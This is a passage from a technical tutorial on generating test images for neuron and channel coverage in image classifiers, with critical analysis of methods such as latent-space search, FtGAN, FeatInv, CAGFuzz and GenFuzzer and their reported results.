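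The penalty also causes a problem for latent vectors with many dimensions, because it pulls them towards a length of 0, where almost no random vector lies. A vector of 100 numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution nearly always has a length of around 10, so one remedy is to penalise the distance from that length instead, using (‖z‖ − 10)².

### Generators as tools for explaining networks

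This method comes from research on explaining networks rather than testing them. *Activation maximisation* searches for the image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, to show what the neuron responds to. Early versions started with random pixels and adjusted them, which often produced unrecognisable patterns. Researchers then added hand-made rules that favoured smooth or blurred images.

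Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced these rules with a generator that earlier work had trained to rebuild photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The generator's latent vector is therefore a list of such activations, with no standard distribution to sample from. Nguyen and colleagues used a small penalty on the vector's length, with a weight of 0.005. They also measured how much each entry varies across real photographs run through CaffeNet, and kept each entry between 0 and three standard deviations. This limit improved the images substantially.

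A tester needs to know how much such images reflect what the neuron responds to and how much they reflect what the generator tends to draw. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by training three networks on 2,000 classes each. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes, and half were altered copies in which the photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged, had their colours swapped, or were blurred, depending on the network. For neurons trained on the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details. The images therefore do reflect the neuron, but the result also shows that a generator trained on real photographs can produce pictures quite unlike them if those pictures activate the target neuron.

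The method worked best when the network under test was CaffeNet itself. It also worked well on a scene classifier with nearly the same architecture, but the images were worse on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, whose architectures differ more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator may fit CaffeNet's features best, or that gradients may weaken in deeper networks. The method also produced poor images of animal and human faces, so a neuron that responds to faces may need a different generator.

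*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion as the generator and searches for a text prompt instead of a latent vector. The prompt is a sentence such as "a picture of a …" with one or more blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes the sentence, and Stable Diffusion turns it into an image for the classifier. All three models stay frozen. DEXTER trains only a vector of 768 numbers, placed in front of the sentence, which influences the words BERT fills in. Choosing a word is normally a discrete step with no gradient, so DEXTER uses a smooth approximation that lets the gradient through.

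The gradient has to pass from the target neuron back through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT, and in early experiments it was too weak to be useful by the end. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second objective close to the learned vector. The program records the words that have activated the target most strongly on average, and trains the vector to make BERT predict them again. The researchers tested this on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 images per class. With several blanks, an average of about 12 images per class activated the target without the second objective, and about 75 did with it. Some classes were activated in all 100 images and others in only 20.

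In half of the 30 classes, the classifier relies mainly on the object itself. For these, a prompt containing just the class name did almost as well as DEXTER's learned prompt (86 images activated the class, against 88). In the other half, the classifier relies mostly on backgrounds and other incidental features, and 63 images from the learned prompt activated the class, against 43 from the class name. If a tester can name what an under-covered neuron responds to, it makes sense to try that name as a prompt before running a search.

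For hidden neurons, most of which have no name, DEXTER can also maximise activation directly. In the "dog sled" class, none of the five most active features in the classifier's second-to-last layer included a sled. The search is slow, taking about ten minutes per class on three high-end H100 processors. If each channel took as long, VGG-16's convolutional channels would take 29 days.

A prompt also gives only coarse control over the image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that methods of this kind inevitably lose information between the image and the prompt. A few words can describe snow but hardly a bright edge at a particular angle in the top left corner. A latent vector is better suited to that kind of target.

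### Turning an explanation tool into a test tool

A coverage test only needs a response above the threshold, whereas an explanation tool looks for the strongest response. The tester should stop the search as soon as h passes the threshold, or the top of the neuron's training range if the aim is boundary coverage. In the two-pixel example, the search would stop at z = 0.706 instead of continuing towards z = 1. Going further makes the image more extreme without covering anything new. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was, so a high activation does not indicate a good test image.

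The test image also needs a label. Nguyen and colleagues didn't need one, and some of their dog images were patches of fur with no complete dog. With a conditional generator, the tester can fix the class and search only over z. Alternatively, the tester can start from the latent vector of a seed image and replace the penalty with λ‖z − z_seed‖², which keeps the result close to the seed. Neither method guarantees that the label holds, so the tester still has to check the images.

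If the target is a channel, h must match how the coverage tool scores channels. If the tool uses the highest output in the channel, the search can raise the largest pre-activation. If the tool uses the average output, the search can raise the average pre-activation until some neurons switch on, and then raise the average output itself.

Adding several targets together, as DLFuzz does, can save time. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this with two neurons, the one that was easier to activate often dominated. A search for "bell pepper" and "candle" could end with a picture of a pepper and no candle. They corrected this by subtracting a penalty for the difference between the two activations. For coverage, a simpler remedy is to drop each neuron from the sum once it passes its threshold, so that the remaining steps target only uncovered neurons.

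### Searching for failures instead of neurons

Recent test generators that work in a latent space mostly directly target wrong answers from the network under test. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) does this with a conditional VAE. For traffic signs, the VAE's latent vector has 16 entries and represents properties such as brightness and size, while the class label determines which sign appears.

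Their program draws a random latent vector, with each entry between −1 and 1, and decodes it with the requested label. It then computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the latent vector and moves every entry by 0.05 in the direction that increases the error. It repeats this 20 times but never lets an entry move more than 0.5 from its starting value. The whole process took about 5 milliseconds per image. The comparison was with random latent vectors and no search:

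| Network under test | Wrong answers, random vectors | Wrong answers, after search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary convolutional | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary convolutional | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 |

The largest ratios come from networks that rarely failed on random images, so the "75 times" figure partly reflects a very low baseline. Gradients are still clearly effective in a latent space, even within a small distance of the starting point.

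An answer counts as wrong in this table if it differs from the label given to the decoder, so a badly drawn sign can count as a classifier failure. With no search, sampling the latent vector's entries from −2 to 2 instead of −0.5 to 0.5 raised the ordinary traffic-sign classifier's failure rate from 2.15% to 32.77%. Speth and colleagues note that vectors far from the origin can decode into unrealistic images, so part of that increase may come from the decoder.

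They also tested whether the method finds a fault they had planted. They retrained the traffic-sign classifier with wrong labels on images that were bright around the edges, then clustered the failing latent vectors. For the "no passing" sign, the centre of one large cluster decoded into a sign with bright surroundings. The original classifier had no cluster nearly as close to the planted fault.

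A tester can target a neuron instead by keeping this program and replacing the classifier's error with the neuron's pre-activation h. The limit of 0.5 then serves the same purpose as the penalty. In the two-pixel example, z can start at 0.4 and reach 0.9, which covers the neuron. With a limit of 0.25, z could reach only 0.65, where h is 0.45, just below the threshold.

Other methods need no gradients, which helps if the tester can't see inside the network. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a seed image and move its latent representation one step towards that of an image from another class. They then replace each part of the result with the nearest entry in a fixed list learned during training, and decode it. The replacement keeps the image close to the kind the decoder saw in training. A neuron search could use the same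 method, but it would have to measure the neuron again after the replacement, which may undo part of the increase in activation.

### Why a search can fail

A search may fail to activate the neuron because it started in the wrong place. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that maximising an activation is generally a non-convex problem, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall.

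The small network from the discussion of concolic testing has such a point. Its target sum was 0.5·h₁ + h₂ − 0.6, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With images from G(z) = (z, 1 − z) and z between 0 and 1, the sum is:

```
z − 1.1     if z > 0.5
0.4 − 2z    if z < 0.5
```

A search from z = 0.8 climbs to z = 1 and stops with a sum of −0.1, so the neuron stays off. A search from z = 0.3 moves the other way and reaches a sum of 0.4 at z = 0, turning the neuron on. Half of random starting points succeed, so ten independent starts would all fail about once in a thousand tries. In real networks, the share of good starting points is unknown and may be tiny. The latent vectors of the images that already come closest to activating the neuron are usually better starting points than random ones.

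More starts won't help if the generator can't make the right image. Take a neuron with the pre-activation h = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The two pixels from G always add up to 1, so h is −0.5 for every z and its gradient with respect to z is 0, although the image (0.9, 0.9) would activate the neuron. Speth and colleagues describe the same limit in their method, which can't produce a fault that the autoencoder doesn't represent. They also had to drop CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, because the autoencoder's images were all blurred.

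If a training image activates the neuron, the tester can quickly check whether a VAE can generate an image that does too. The tester encodes the training image, decodes it, and measures the neuron's activation on the result. If the activation has mostly disappeared, the VAE loses the detail that the neuron responds to, and the tester needs another generator. If the neuron still activates, the training image's latent vector is a good starting point for the search.

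The search can also produce an image that passes the threshold but is useless as a test. The neuron might respond to a faint grid pattern left by the generator, or to a texture spread across the background, while the object it normally responds to is missing. A larger penalty and early stopping make this less likely but don't rule it out.

Some of these artefacts are fragile. To detect them, a tester can save the image as an ordinary file, which rounds the pixel values, then shift it by a pixel or blur it slightly, and measure the neuron again. If the activation drops back below the threshold, it probably came from fine detail that no camera would reproduce. An artefact such as a misplaced texture can survive these changes, and finding it takes a person or a separate validity check. The tester can also compare the new image with the training images that activate the neuron most. If those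 all show wheels and the new one doesn't, the tester should leave the neuron on the list of gaps.

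## Training a generator to control a chosen channel

A latent-space search starts from scratch for every image. A tester who wants many images for one channel can instead train a generator that takes the desired activation as an input. During training, the tested network's activations on each generated image help determine how the generator's weights change. After training, each image needs only one pass through the generator.

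FtGAN, the generator from *Testing the Channels of Convolutional Neural Networks*, controls one channel at a time. It takes a seed image and a desired intensity (the sum of the channel's activations) and returns an altered copy of the seed. Choi and colleagues set the desired intensity to between 0.33 and 3 times the seed's, so for a seed with an intensity of 10, it can range from 3.3 to 30.

### FtGAN's four losses

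Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The *adversarial loss* is the usual GAN loss and is lower for images that the discriminator scores as real.

The *intensity loss* brings in the network under test. Let T_c(x) be the intensity of channel c on image x, x the seed, x′ the new image, I the desired intensity and L the set of channels in c's layer:

```
L_int = |T_c(x′) − I|  +  ( Σ |T_k(x′) − T_k(x)| ) / (|L| − 1)

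(the sum runs over every channel k in L except c)
```

The loss is the distance between the chosen channel's intensity and the requested intensity, plus the average change in the layer's other channels. Suppose the seed's intensity is 10, the request is 30, the new image reaches 24, and the other channels change by 0.5 on average. The loss is |24 − 30| + 0.5 = 6.5. An image that reached exactly 30 but changed the other channels by 7 on average would be worse, with a loss of 7.

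Because the second term is an average, it can hide a large change in a single channel. In a layer of 384 channels, an average drift of 0.5 could mean that one channel moved by 191.5 and the rest did not change. The term also conflicts with the greedy channel selection, which relies on correlated channels moving together. If two correlated channels are in the same layer, the loss penalises the generator for moving the second along with the first.

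The *auxiliary regression loss* uses a second output of the discriminator, which estimates the channel's intensity from the image alone. Training on real images moves this estimate towards the intensity measured in the network under test. The generator is then trained to produce images whose estimated intensity matches the requested one. This probably helps to keep the images realistic, because a faint pattern that satisfies the intensity loss might not resemble the real images with high channel intensity that the estimator has learned from.

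The *reconstruction loss* applies when the requested intensity is the seed's own, so the generator should return the seed unchanged. The loss is the total absolute difference between the pixels of the output and the seed. Choi and colleagues give this loss a weight of 100, the auxiliary loss 5 and the adversarial loss 1, so that the terms have similar sizes. The weight of the intensity loss depends on the dataset and is 0.5 for celebrity faces.

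None of the four losses uses a class label or the classifier's answer, so nothing in the training explicitly preserves the label.

### Seeds that leave the channel inactive

FtGAN sets the requested intensity of a channel as a multiple of its intensity on the seed image, which causes a problem for under-covered channels. If the seed doesn't activate the channel at all, every multiple is 0, so the tester can only request an inactive channel.

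A weakly active seed may also fail to reach the target intensity. If the channel's highest intensity in training was 25, boundary coverage requires an intensity above 25. With the multiplier at its upper limit of 3, a seed with an intensity of 10 can reach 30, but one with an intensity of 5 can reach only 15.

If no seed activates the channel, the tester could train FtGAN with absolute intensities from the channel's training range instead of multiples. Choi and colleagues did not try this. The intensity loss would also have to use the sums before the ReLU, as in a latent-space search. A channel that almost no training image activates would still be hard to activate, because FtGAN can vary only attributes found in its training data.

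### The unexpectedness score

FtGAN produces thousands of images for each channel, too many to inspect. Choi and colleagues therefore rank the channels by an *unexpectedness score*, which measures how much the generated images disturb the usual relations between channels.

To compute it, the tester takes the training images of one class and calculates the correlation between the intensities of every pair of channels in the tested layer. The 5% of pairs with the highest correlations serve as a reference. The tester then calculates the same correlations on the generated images of that class and adds up the absolute differences. With three reference pairs, the calculation might look like this:

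| Channel pair | Correlation, training images | Correlation, generated images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B and D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Most of the 0.65 score comes from A and C, which normally rise and fall together but hardly do so on the generated images.

The score assumes that similar images produce similar correlations. To check this, Choi and colleagues trained a network to recognise the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and compared the correlations for its 100 narrower classes. In 18 of the 20 broad classes, the narrower classes had correlations more similar to one another's than to those of narrower classes in other broad classes. The two exceptions contained widely varied images, such as clouds, forests and seas.

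The score is calculated by comparing generated images with real ones, so anything unnatural in the generated images may also raise it. Because a high score does not prove a fault, Choi and colleagues use it only to decide which images a person should look at first.

### Experiments with planted faults

To test whether FtGAN exposes faults, Choi and colleagues trained two AlexNet digit classifiers on a mixture of normal and altered digits. The altered digits had thickened strokes for one network and swollen strokes for the other, and all of them were labeled 0. Both networks were 99% accurate on normal digits, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the fault, but accuracy was only 2% on thickened digits and 1% on swollen ones.

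The researchers selected 20 channels in each network, trained FtGAN for each channel and examined the five with the highest unexpectedness scores. In each network, controlling one of these five channels changed the stroke width and caused many wrong answers. That channel ranked second of 20 for unexpectedness in the thickened-digit network and fourth in the swollen-digit network.

Layers have different numbers of channel pairs, so Choi and colleagues also normalise the score, which in effect gives the average difference per pair. The faulty channel ranked second by the raw sum and fourth by the normalised score. Its normalised score was 0.0275 and the sixth-placed channel's was 0.0267, so a slightly different set of images could have pushed the faulty one out of the top five.

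They planted similar faults in face-recognition networks. One VGG-16 identified anyone with green hair as a particular person, and another identified anyone with pale skin as a different person. Two ResNet-50 networks had the same two faults. The faulty channels ranked third of 40 in both VGG-16 networks, and second and first of 60 in the ResNet-50 networks.

Wrong answers became more common as the range of requested intensities widened:

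| Intensity as a multiple of the seed's | Thickened digits | Swollen digits | Green hair (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 2.0 | 31.8% | 16.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.7 to 3.0 | 67.8% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.5 to 4.0 | 84.8% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| 0.4 to 4.5 | 89.0% | 90.2% | 89.4% |

The planted fault may not explain the whole increase. The last two rows exceed the upper limit of 3 that Choi and colleagues give for their experiments, and the researchers noticed that digits already tended to become noisier at 2.25 times the seed's intensity. Some of the images may therefore be invalid, and a wrong answer on an unreadable digit is not a fault. The pale-skin VGG-16 needed even wider ranges, with 7.3% wrong answers for multiples up to 4 and 88.8% for multiples up to 8. The tables cover only faulty networks, so they don't show how often a healthy network would fail on equally distorted images. The first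 row is the most trustworthy because its images are closest to the seeds.

The identities given in the wrong answers are better evidence than the number of wrong answers. For the most faulty channel in the pale-skin VGG-16, 60% of the wrong answers were the person chosen for the planted fault. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce that person so often. Choi and colleagues also ran TensorFuzz and an attack that edits facial attributes, and both produced wrong answers, but not the planted identity.

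They then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. On the images for the green-hair network, it highlighted both the hair and the eyes, which the generator had also turned green, so changing one channel's intensity can change more than one visible attribute.

A tester can produce a stronger effect without such extreme requests by passing an image through two FtGANs, each trained for a different channel. In the swollen-digit network, raising two channels to 1.5 times their original intensity caused more errors than raising either one alone.

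Choi and colleagues knew which faults they had planted, so they could much more easily recognise a channel that thickens strokes as suspicious. The faults were also severe, affecting nearly every altered image. The experiments show that FtGAN can help a person find this kind of fault, but they do not measure how often it would reveal a subtle fault that nobody expects.

### Faces and driving without planted faults

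Choi and colleagues also tested networks without planted faults. For an AlexNet that detects facial attributes, one channel controlled face colour. Raising it turned some pale faces pinkish, and the network then classified people labelled "young" as "not young". Another channel changed apparent age, and some faces switched from "not male" to "male", but only those that already looked gender-neutral. Choi and colleagues therefore considered the behaviour reasonable, and the channel's unexpectedness score was low.

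The driving example uses a public network trained for CARLA, a driving simulator. FtGAN's images had a worn centre line, a different road texture or different colours, and some caused the network to steer wrongly. Worn road markings are a realistic hazard, so a tester could follow up with real photographs. For other channels, FtGAN only added grid or X-shaped patterns, which a camera would rarely record.

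These results are selected examples, and Choi and colleagues describe their evaluation as mainly qualitative. They give no error rate for the driving network and did not have people judge what share of the generated images remained valid. In one picture a worn centre line changes the steering, but it is unclear whether this failure is rare or common.

### FuzzGAN and coverage of the whole network

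*FuzzGAN* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a generator to raise neuron coverage but does not target a chosen channel. It starts with an auxiliary-classifier GAN, a conditional GAN whose discriminator also predicts the class of each image. This prediction task trains the generator to draw the class that the tester requests. FuzzGAN adds the goals of finding inputs that the network under test misclassifies and raising neuron coverage.

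Neuron coverage is a count that changes only when a neuron crosses the threshold, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere and it cannot be used directly as a loss. The generator can instead minimize the total shortfall of the uncovered neurons, Σ max(0, t − h), where h is a neuron's value before the ReLU and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, two neurons with values of −0.1 and 0.4 have a total shortfall of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Raising either value reduces the loss, even if the neuron remains uncovered.

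FuzzGAN generates each test image from a latent vector and a class label, without a seed image, so the images don't have to resemble existing test images. This avoids FtGAN's problem with inactive seeds but leaves no original image to compare with the new one. The requested class is the only label, and the objective of causing misclassifications may move the image away from that class, while the discriminator's class prediction counteracts this.

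Han and colleagues report high neuron coverage and realistic, valid images on two networks with classical architectures. Retraining on the images also improved the networks. The main drawback for a tester who wants to activate specific neurons is that total coverage can rise as neurons that are easy to activate are covered, while the target neurons stay inactive.

### FeatInv and editing a whole layer

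A third kind of generator takes the activations of an entire layer as its input. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trains a diffusion model to turn these activations back into an image. For ResNet-50, the input is 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 positions each, taken just before the network averages each channel.

The generator uses ControlNet, a method that leaves a pretrained diffusion model unchanged and trains copies of some of its blocks. The copies receive the tested network's activations, enlarged to fit the diffusion model, and add their outputs to those of the original blocks. Training uses the ordinary diffusion task of removing noise from photographs, with no loss that measures whether the finished image reproduces the activations.

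Neukirch and colleagues later measured this on 10,000 reconstructed ImageNet photographs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 are newer classifiers than ResNet-50.

| Network | Median cosine similarity | Same top label as the original |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% |
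| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% |

The images often keep the main subject, but their activations are far from an exact match. Control is much worse if the generator receives only each channel's average. Cosine similarity then falls to between 0.09 and 0.18, and the top label matches in about a fifth of cases. The tester therefore has to supply values for every position.

To use FeatInv for coverage, a tester would take the activations for a seed image, raise the under-covered channel and generate an image from the result. Neukirch and colleagues did not do this, but they did alter activations in other ways. In one experiment, they split ConvNeXt's activations for photographs of indigo buntings, which are small blue birds, into three "concepts", or groups of directions in the space of activations. They reduced one concept at a time to 25% and generated images from the original and altered activations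 with the same starting noise. Depending on the concept, the images differed in the background, the bird's head and breast, or the branches and leaves.

Reducing values worked better than increasing them. Neukirch and colleagues suspect that increased values can exceed any the generator received in training. This is a problem for coverage testers because boundary coverage requires such values.

Blending the activations of two photographs typically gave the lowest cosine similarity when the blend was equal, which suggests that the average may not correspond to any natural image. Replacing one region of an image's activations with those from another photograph mainly changed the matching region of the picture. This method is probably more promising for a tester, because a patch copied from a real image keeps every value within its normal range. The patch could come from a training photograph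 that activates the under-covered channel.

A diffusion model can return a plausible picture even when no real image could produce the requested activations. Neukirch and colleagues say that using FeatInv reliably would require a way to detect such requests, which it lacks. The tester must therefore run every generated image through the network under test and measure the channel's activation again.

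FeatInv also draws a new picture instead of editing the seed, so details unrelated to the target may change. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar generator but first finds the noise from which the generator would reproduce a given image. Decoding that noise with altered activations produces an edited version of the image. This method does not guarantee that everything else stays the same, but a tester would have a better reason to keep the seed's label than with FeatInv.

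### Training per target or searching per image

FtGAN saves time by sharing most of the training between channels. Choi and colleagues first train it to produce realistic images without the network under test, then fine-tune a copy for each channel. Fine-tuning took ten minutes per channel for house numbers and an hour for celebrity faces on one Titan XP, a graphics card from 2017. This was less than a quarter of the time needed for the first stage, so the first stage must have taken more than four hours for faces.

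Training pays off only if the tester needs enough images. If fine-tuning takes F seconds, a search takes s seconds per image and the trained generator takes g, the two methods take equal time at:

```
number of images = F / (s − g)
```

The search by Speth and colleagues took about 5 milliseconds per image with a small VAE. Even if g were 0, ten minutes of fine-tuning would save time overall only after 120,000 images. Maryam and colleagues measured 961 milliseconds per image with Stable Diffusion. At that speed, a 20-step search takes at least 19 seconds, and an hour of fine-tuning saves time overall after about 190 images. These times come from different machines and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

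Training FeatInv took 45 to 60 hours on two L40 graphics cards, or 90 to 120 card-hours, for each network and layer. Divided among ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, that is about three card-minutes per channel, less than FtGAN needs. Generating an image takes about four seconds. But the short training time per channel is useful only if raising a single channel works reliably, and the experiments so far suggest that it may not.

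A tester closing a list of coverage gaps usually needs only a few images per neuron or channel, so it takes less work to start by searching with an existing generator. A generator trained to control a chosen channel is more useful for examining one suspicious channel closely. With FtGAN, the tester can take one seed image, raise the channel's intensity in small steps and find the point at which the network's prediction changes.

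## Generating many images and keeping those that add coverage

A tester can also use a generator that has no connection to the network under test. The generator makes many images, a script runs each one through the network, and the tester keeps only those that activate a neuron the test set had missed. This requires no gradients and no training for particular channels, so the generator can even be an online service whose weights the tester never sees. The drawback is that most of the images may add no coverage and have to be discarded.

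### The generate-and-filter loop

The method comes from *coverage-guided fuzzing*, a technique for testing ordinary software. A fuzzer changes an input at random, runs the program on it, and keeps the changed input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. The kept inputs then serve as starting points for further changes. For images, the loop looks like this:

```
covered ← neurons that the present test set activates
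pool    ← test images that the network classifies correctly
kept    ← nothing yet

repeat until the budget runs out:
    seed  ← an image picked from pool
    image ← generator(seed)
    if fidelity(image) < δ, discard image and start the next round
    new   ← neurons that image activates and that are not in covered
    if new is empty, discard image
    otherwise add image to kept and to pool, and add new to covered
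```

The fidelity score is an automatic estimate of whether the image is still usable, such as its similarity to the seed, and δ is the lowest score the tester accepts. The tester can target specific neurons by marking all others as covered from the start.

Tools differ in what they count as added coverage. The loop above keeps an image if it activates a neuron that no earlier image activated. This is the usual rule, and *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses it. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) instead keeps an image if it activates more neurons than its seed. In the paper's example, the seed activates 32 of 100 neurons and the new image activates 35, so the new image stays.

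The four-neuron table shows why this is a poor rule for covering new neurons. At a threshold of 0.5, the three test images cover neurons 1 and 2, and image A activates only neuron 1. Suppose the generator makes two images from A, one that activates neurons 1 and 2 and one that activates only neuron 3. The rule compares each image with its seed, A, so it keeps the first, which adds no coverage, and discards the second, which would cover neuron 3. A tester who uses CAGFuzz should therefore replace this rule.

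The choice of seeds also matters. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran such loops for 15,000 rounds on four image datasets, using fog, blur and similar transformations instead of a generative model. They measured the share of starting images that led to at least one misclassified image. TensorFuzz's selection method, which mostly picks from the newest images in the pool, reached only 7%. A method that makes an image less likely to be picked the more often it has been used reached 65%, and limiting each starting image to about 100 uses reached 78%. CAGFuzz also favours the newest images, so it may neglect most of its starting images in the same way. If only a few seeds can lead to images that activate a neuron, the loop may never pick any of them.

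### CAGFuzz

CAGFuzz generates images with a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two collections of images. For example, one generator turns photographs into Van Gogh-style paintings and the other turns such paintings into photographs. Besides the usual GAN loss, training penalises the difference between an image and the result of translating it into the other collection's style and back.

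Zhang and colleagues split a single dataset, such as MNIST, into two equal halves and train a CycleGAN to translate between them. To make a test image, they send a seed through both generators and use what comes back:

```
x  →  P(x)  →  Q(P(x)) = x′
```

The network under test is not used to train the CycleGAN. Training penalises any difference between x and x′, so a perfectly trained CycleGAN would return the seed unchanged. The new images differ from their seeds mainly in details that the round trip fails to restore, and Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as invisible to the human eye. As with DLFuzz, changes this small mostly activate neurons already close to their thresholds.

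To check fidelity, CAGFuzz runs the seed and the new image through VGG-19, a photograph classifier, takes 4,096 numbers for each from one of its last layers, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. The *CAGFuzz* paper describes two different rules for using this score. In the overview, an image passes if its similarity is above 0.9, but in the algorithm, the five most similar images pass, however low their scores. Picking the most similar images also favours those that changed least, which are probably the least likely to activate anything new.

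Even the 0.9 limit allows images to drift, because a kept image can become a seed and the check compares each new image only with its immediate seed. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Two such changes in the same direction double the angle, and the similarity to the original image falls to 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. Comparing every image with the original test image it descends from would prevent this.

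Zhang and colleagues measured neuron coverage on nine networks. They compared CAGFuzz with *DeepXplore* and with eight image transformations from DeepHunter, another fuzzing tool.

| Network and dataset | Training images | CAGFuzz | DeepHunter's transformations | *DeepXplore* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 38.46% | 46.15% | 53.84% | 57.69% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 72.41% | 79.31% | 80.17% | 81.89% |
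| LeNet-5, MNIST | 86.44% | 93.22% | 88.98% | 87.28% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 50.99% | 62.32% | 59.71% | 55.39% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 55.33% | 58.51% | 57.34% | 56.02% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 75.04% | 75.74% | 78.62% | 75.37% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 13.33% | 14.54% | 14.07% | 13.68% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 13.98% | 16.36% | 15.24% | 14.01% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.88% | 78.26% | 76.44% | 77.96% |

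CAGFuzz had the highest coverage on six of the nine networks, but its lead was at most 4.2 percentage points, and at most 1.1 on ImageNet. Simple transformations, which need no generator, did almost as well.

The first two columns of percentages come from separate sets of images, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the number of newly covered neurons. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons by Zhang and colleagues' count. The training images covered 20 of them and the generated images covered 24, so at least 4 are new. If the two sets of images covered no neurons in common, all 24 would be new. To measure the gain, the tester has to compute coverage for the original images alone and for the original and generated images together.

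One argument for a generator that uses no information about the network is that its images may suit other networks too. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding generated images to very small training sets. CAGFuzz's images raised LeNet-1's accuracy from 59% to 72.6%. Images from an attack that used LeNet-1's own gradients raised it to 70.6%, and images from the same attack on LeNet-4 raised it to 66.6%. This order fits the argument, but they sampled only 40 test images, four per digit. Each image therefore counts for 2.5 percentage points, which is more than CAGFuzz's 2-point lead over the attack on LeNet-1.

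### GenFuzzer

GenFuzzer, which Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2023), in *Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI*, introduced, makes much larger changes. It replaces the main object in a photograph with an object of another class:

1. It picks a seed image at random, with its label and a caption.
2. Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects, marks the area of the main object.
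3. A language-processing program swaps the object's name in the caption for another class. In the printed example, a dog wearing sunglasses in the back seat of a car becomes a panda.
4. Stable Diffusion fills the marked area to match the new caption and leaves the rest of the photograph in place. The class named in the prompt becomes the image's label.
5. The tool repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other class, discards images with low fidelity scores, and keeps those that raise coverage.

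The classifier can only be tested on classes it was trained to recognize. Missaoui and colleagues used the COCO photograph collection, whose ten animal classes do not include pandas, so the printed panda example would not be a fair test of the classifier.

An image's class largely determines which neurons it activates, so painting a sheep into an image will mostly activate neurons that other pictures of sheep already activate. Unusual combinations, such as a sheep in a car, are more likely to add coverage. Such pictures can be valid, but the network may never receive one in use.

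Missaoui and colleagues tested three networks: a VGG19 on COCO's animals, a LeNet5 on CIFAR-10 and an All-ConvNet on photographs of leaves. For comparison, they ran the same loop with random noise added to the seed in place of Stable Diffusion. At an activation threshold of 0.7, average neuron coverage over ten runs was:

| Network and dataset | Original test set | GenFuzzer | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
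| VGG19, COCO | 5.93% | 13.21% | 4.86% |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 54.90% | 67.20% | 46.99% |
| All-ConvNet, Leaves | 25.44% | 32.90% | 8.29% |

Missaoui and colleagues describe these results as the effect of adding the new images to the test set. This can't be true of the noise column, because adding images never lowers neuron coverage. Boundary coverage on CIFAR-10 also fell with GenFuzzer's own images, from 1.61% to 0.73%. The most likely explanation is that they measured only the new images.

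If so, GenFuzzer's gain in neuron coverage is real and may be larger than it looks. The combined set covers at least as many neurons as whichever of its two parts covers more, and at most the sum of both, so its coverage for COCO is between 13.21% and 19.14%. We can infer little from the noise column about how much coverage noise would add, because its 4.86% might consist entirely of neurons that the test set already covers, or entirely of new ones.

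The comparison with noise also seems to involve very different numbers of images, and a larger set tends to cover more neurons. On CIFAR-10, 226 of GenFuzzer's images passed one of the fidelity checks, compared with 7 noisy images. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of images or the same computing time.

GenFuzzer has three fidelity measures to choose from. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the new image with those of the seed. FID compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, and its inventors designed it for whole collections of images rather than single pairs. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, in this case the prompt. The share of images that passed depended heavily on the measure:

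| Dataset | Images generated | SSIM | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2,750 | 49.44% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| Leaves | 1,260 | 58.54% | 89.04% | 97.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,800 | 28.88% | 8.11% | 20.56% |

SSIM is an odd choice for this tool because it penalises an image for differing from its seed, and the tool is meant to replace the object in the seed. CLIP is the only one of the three that takes the requested class into account, so it is the most direct check of the label. The next section discusses how far testers can trust any automatic check.

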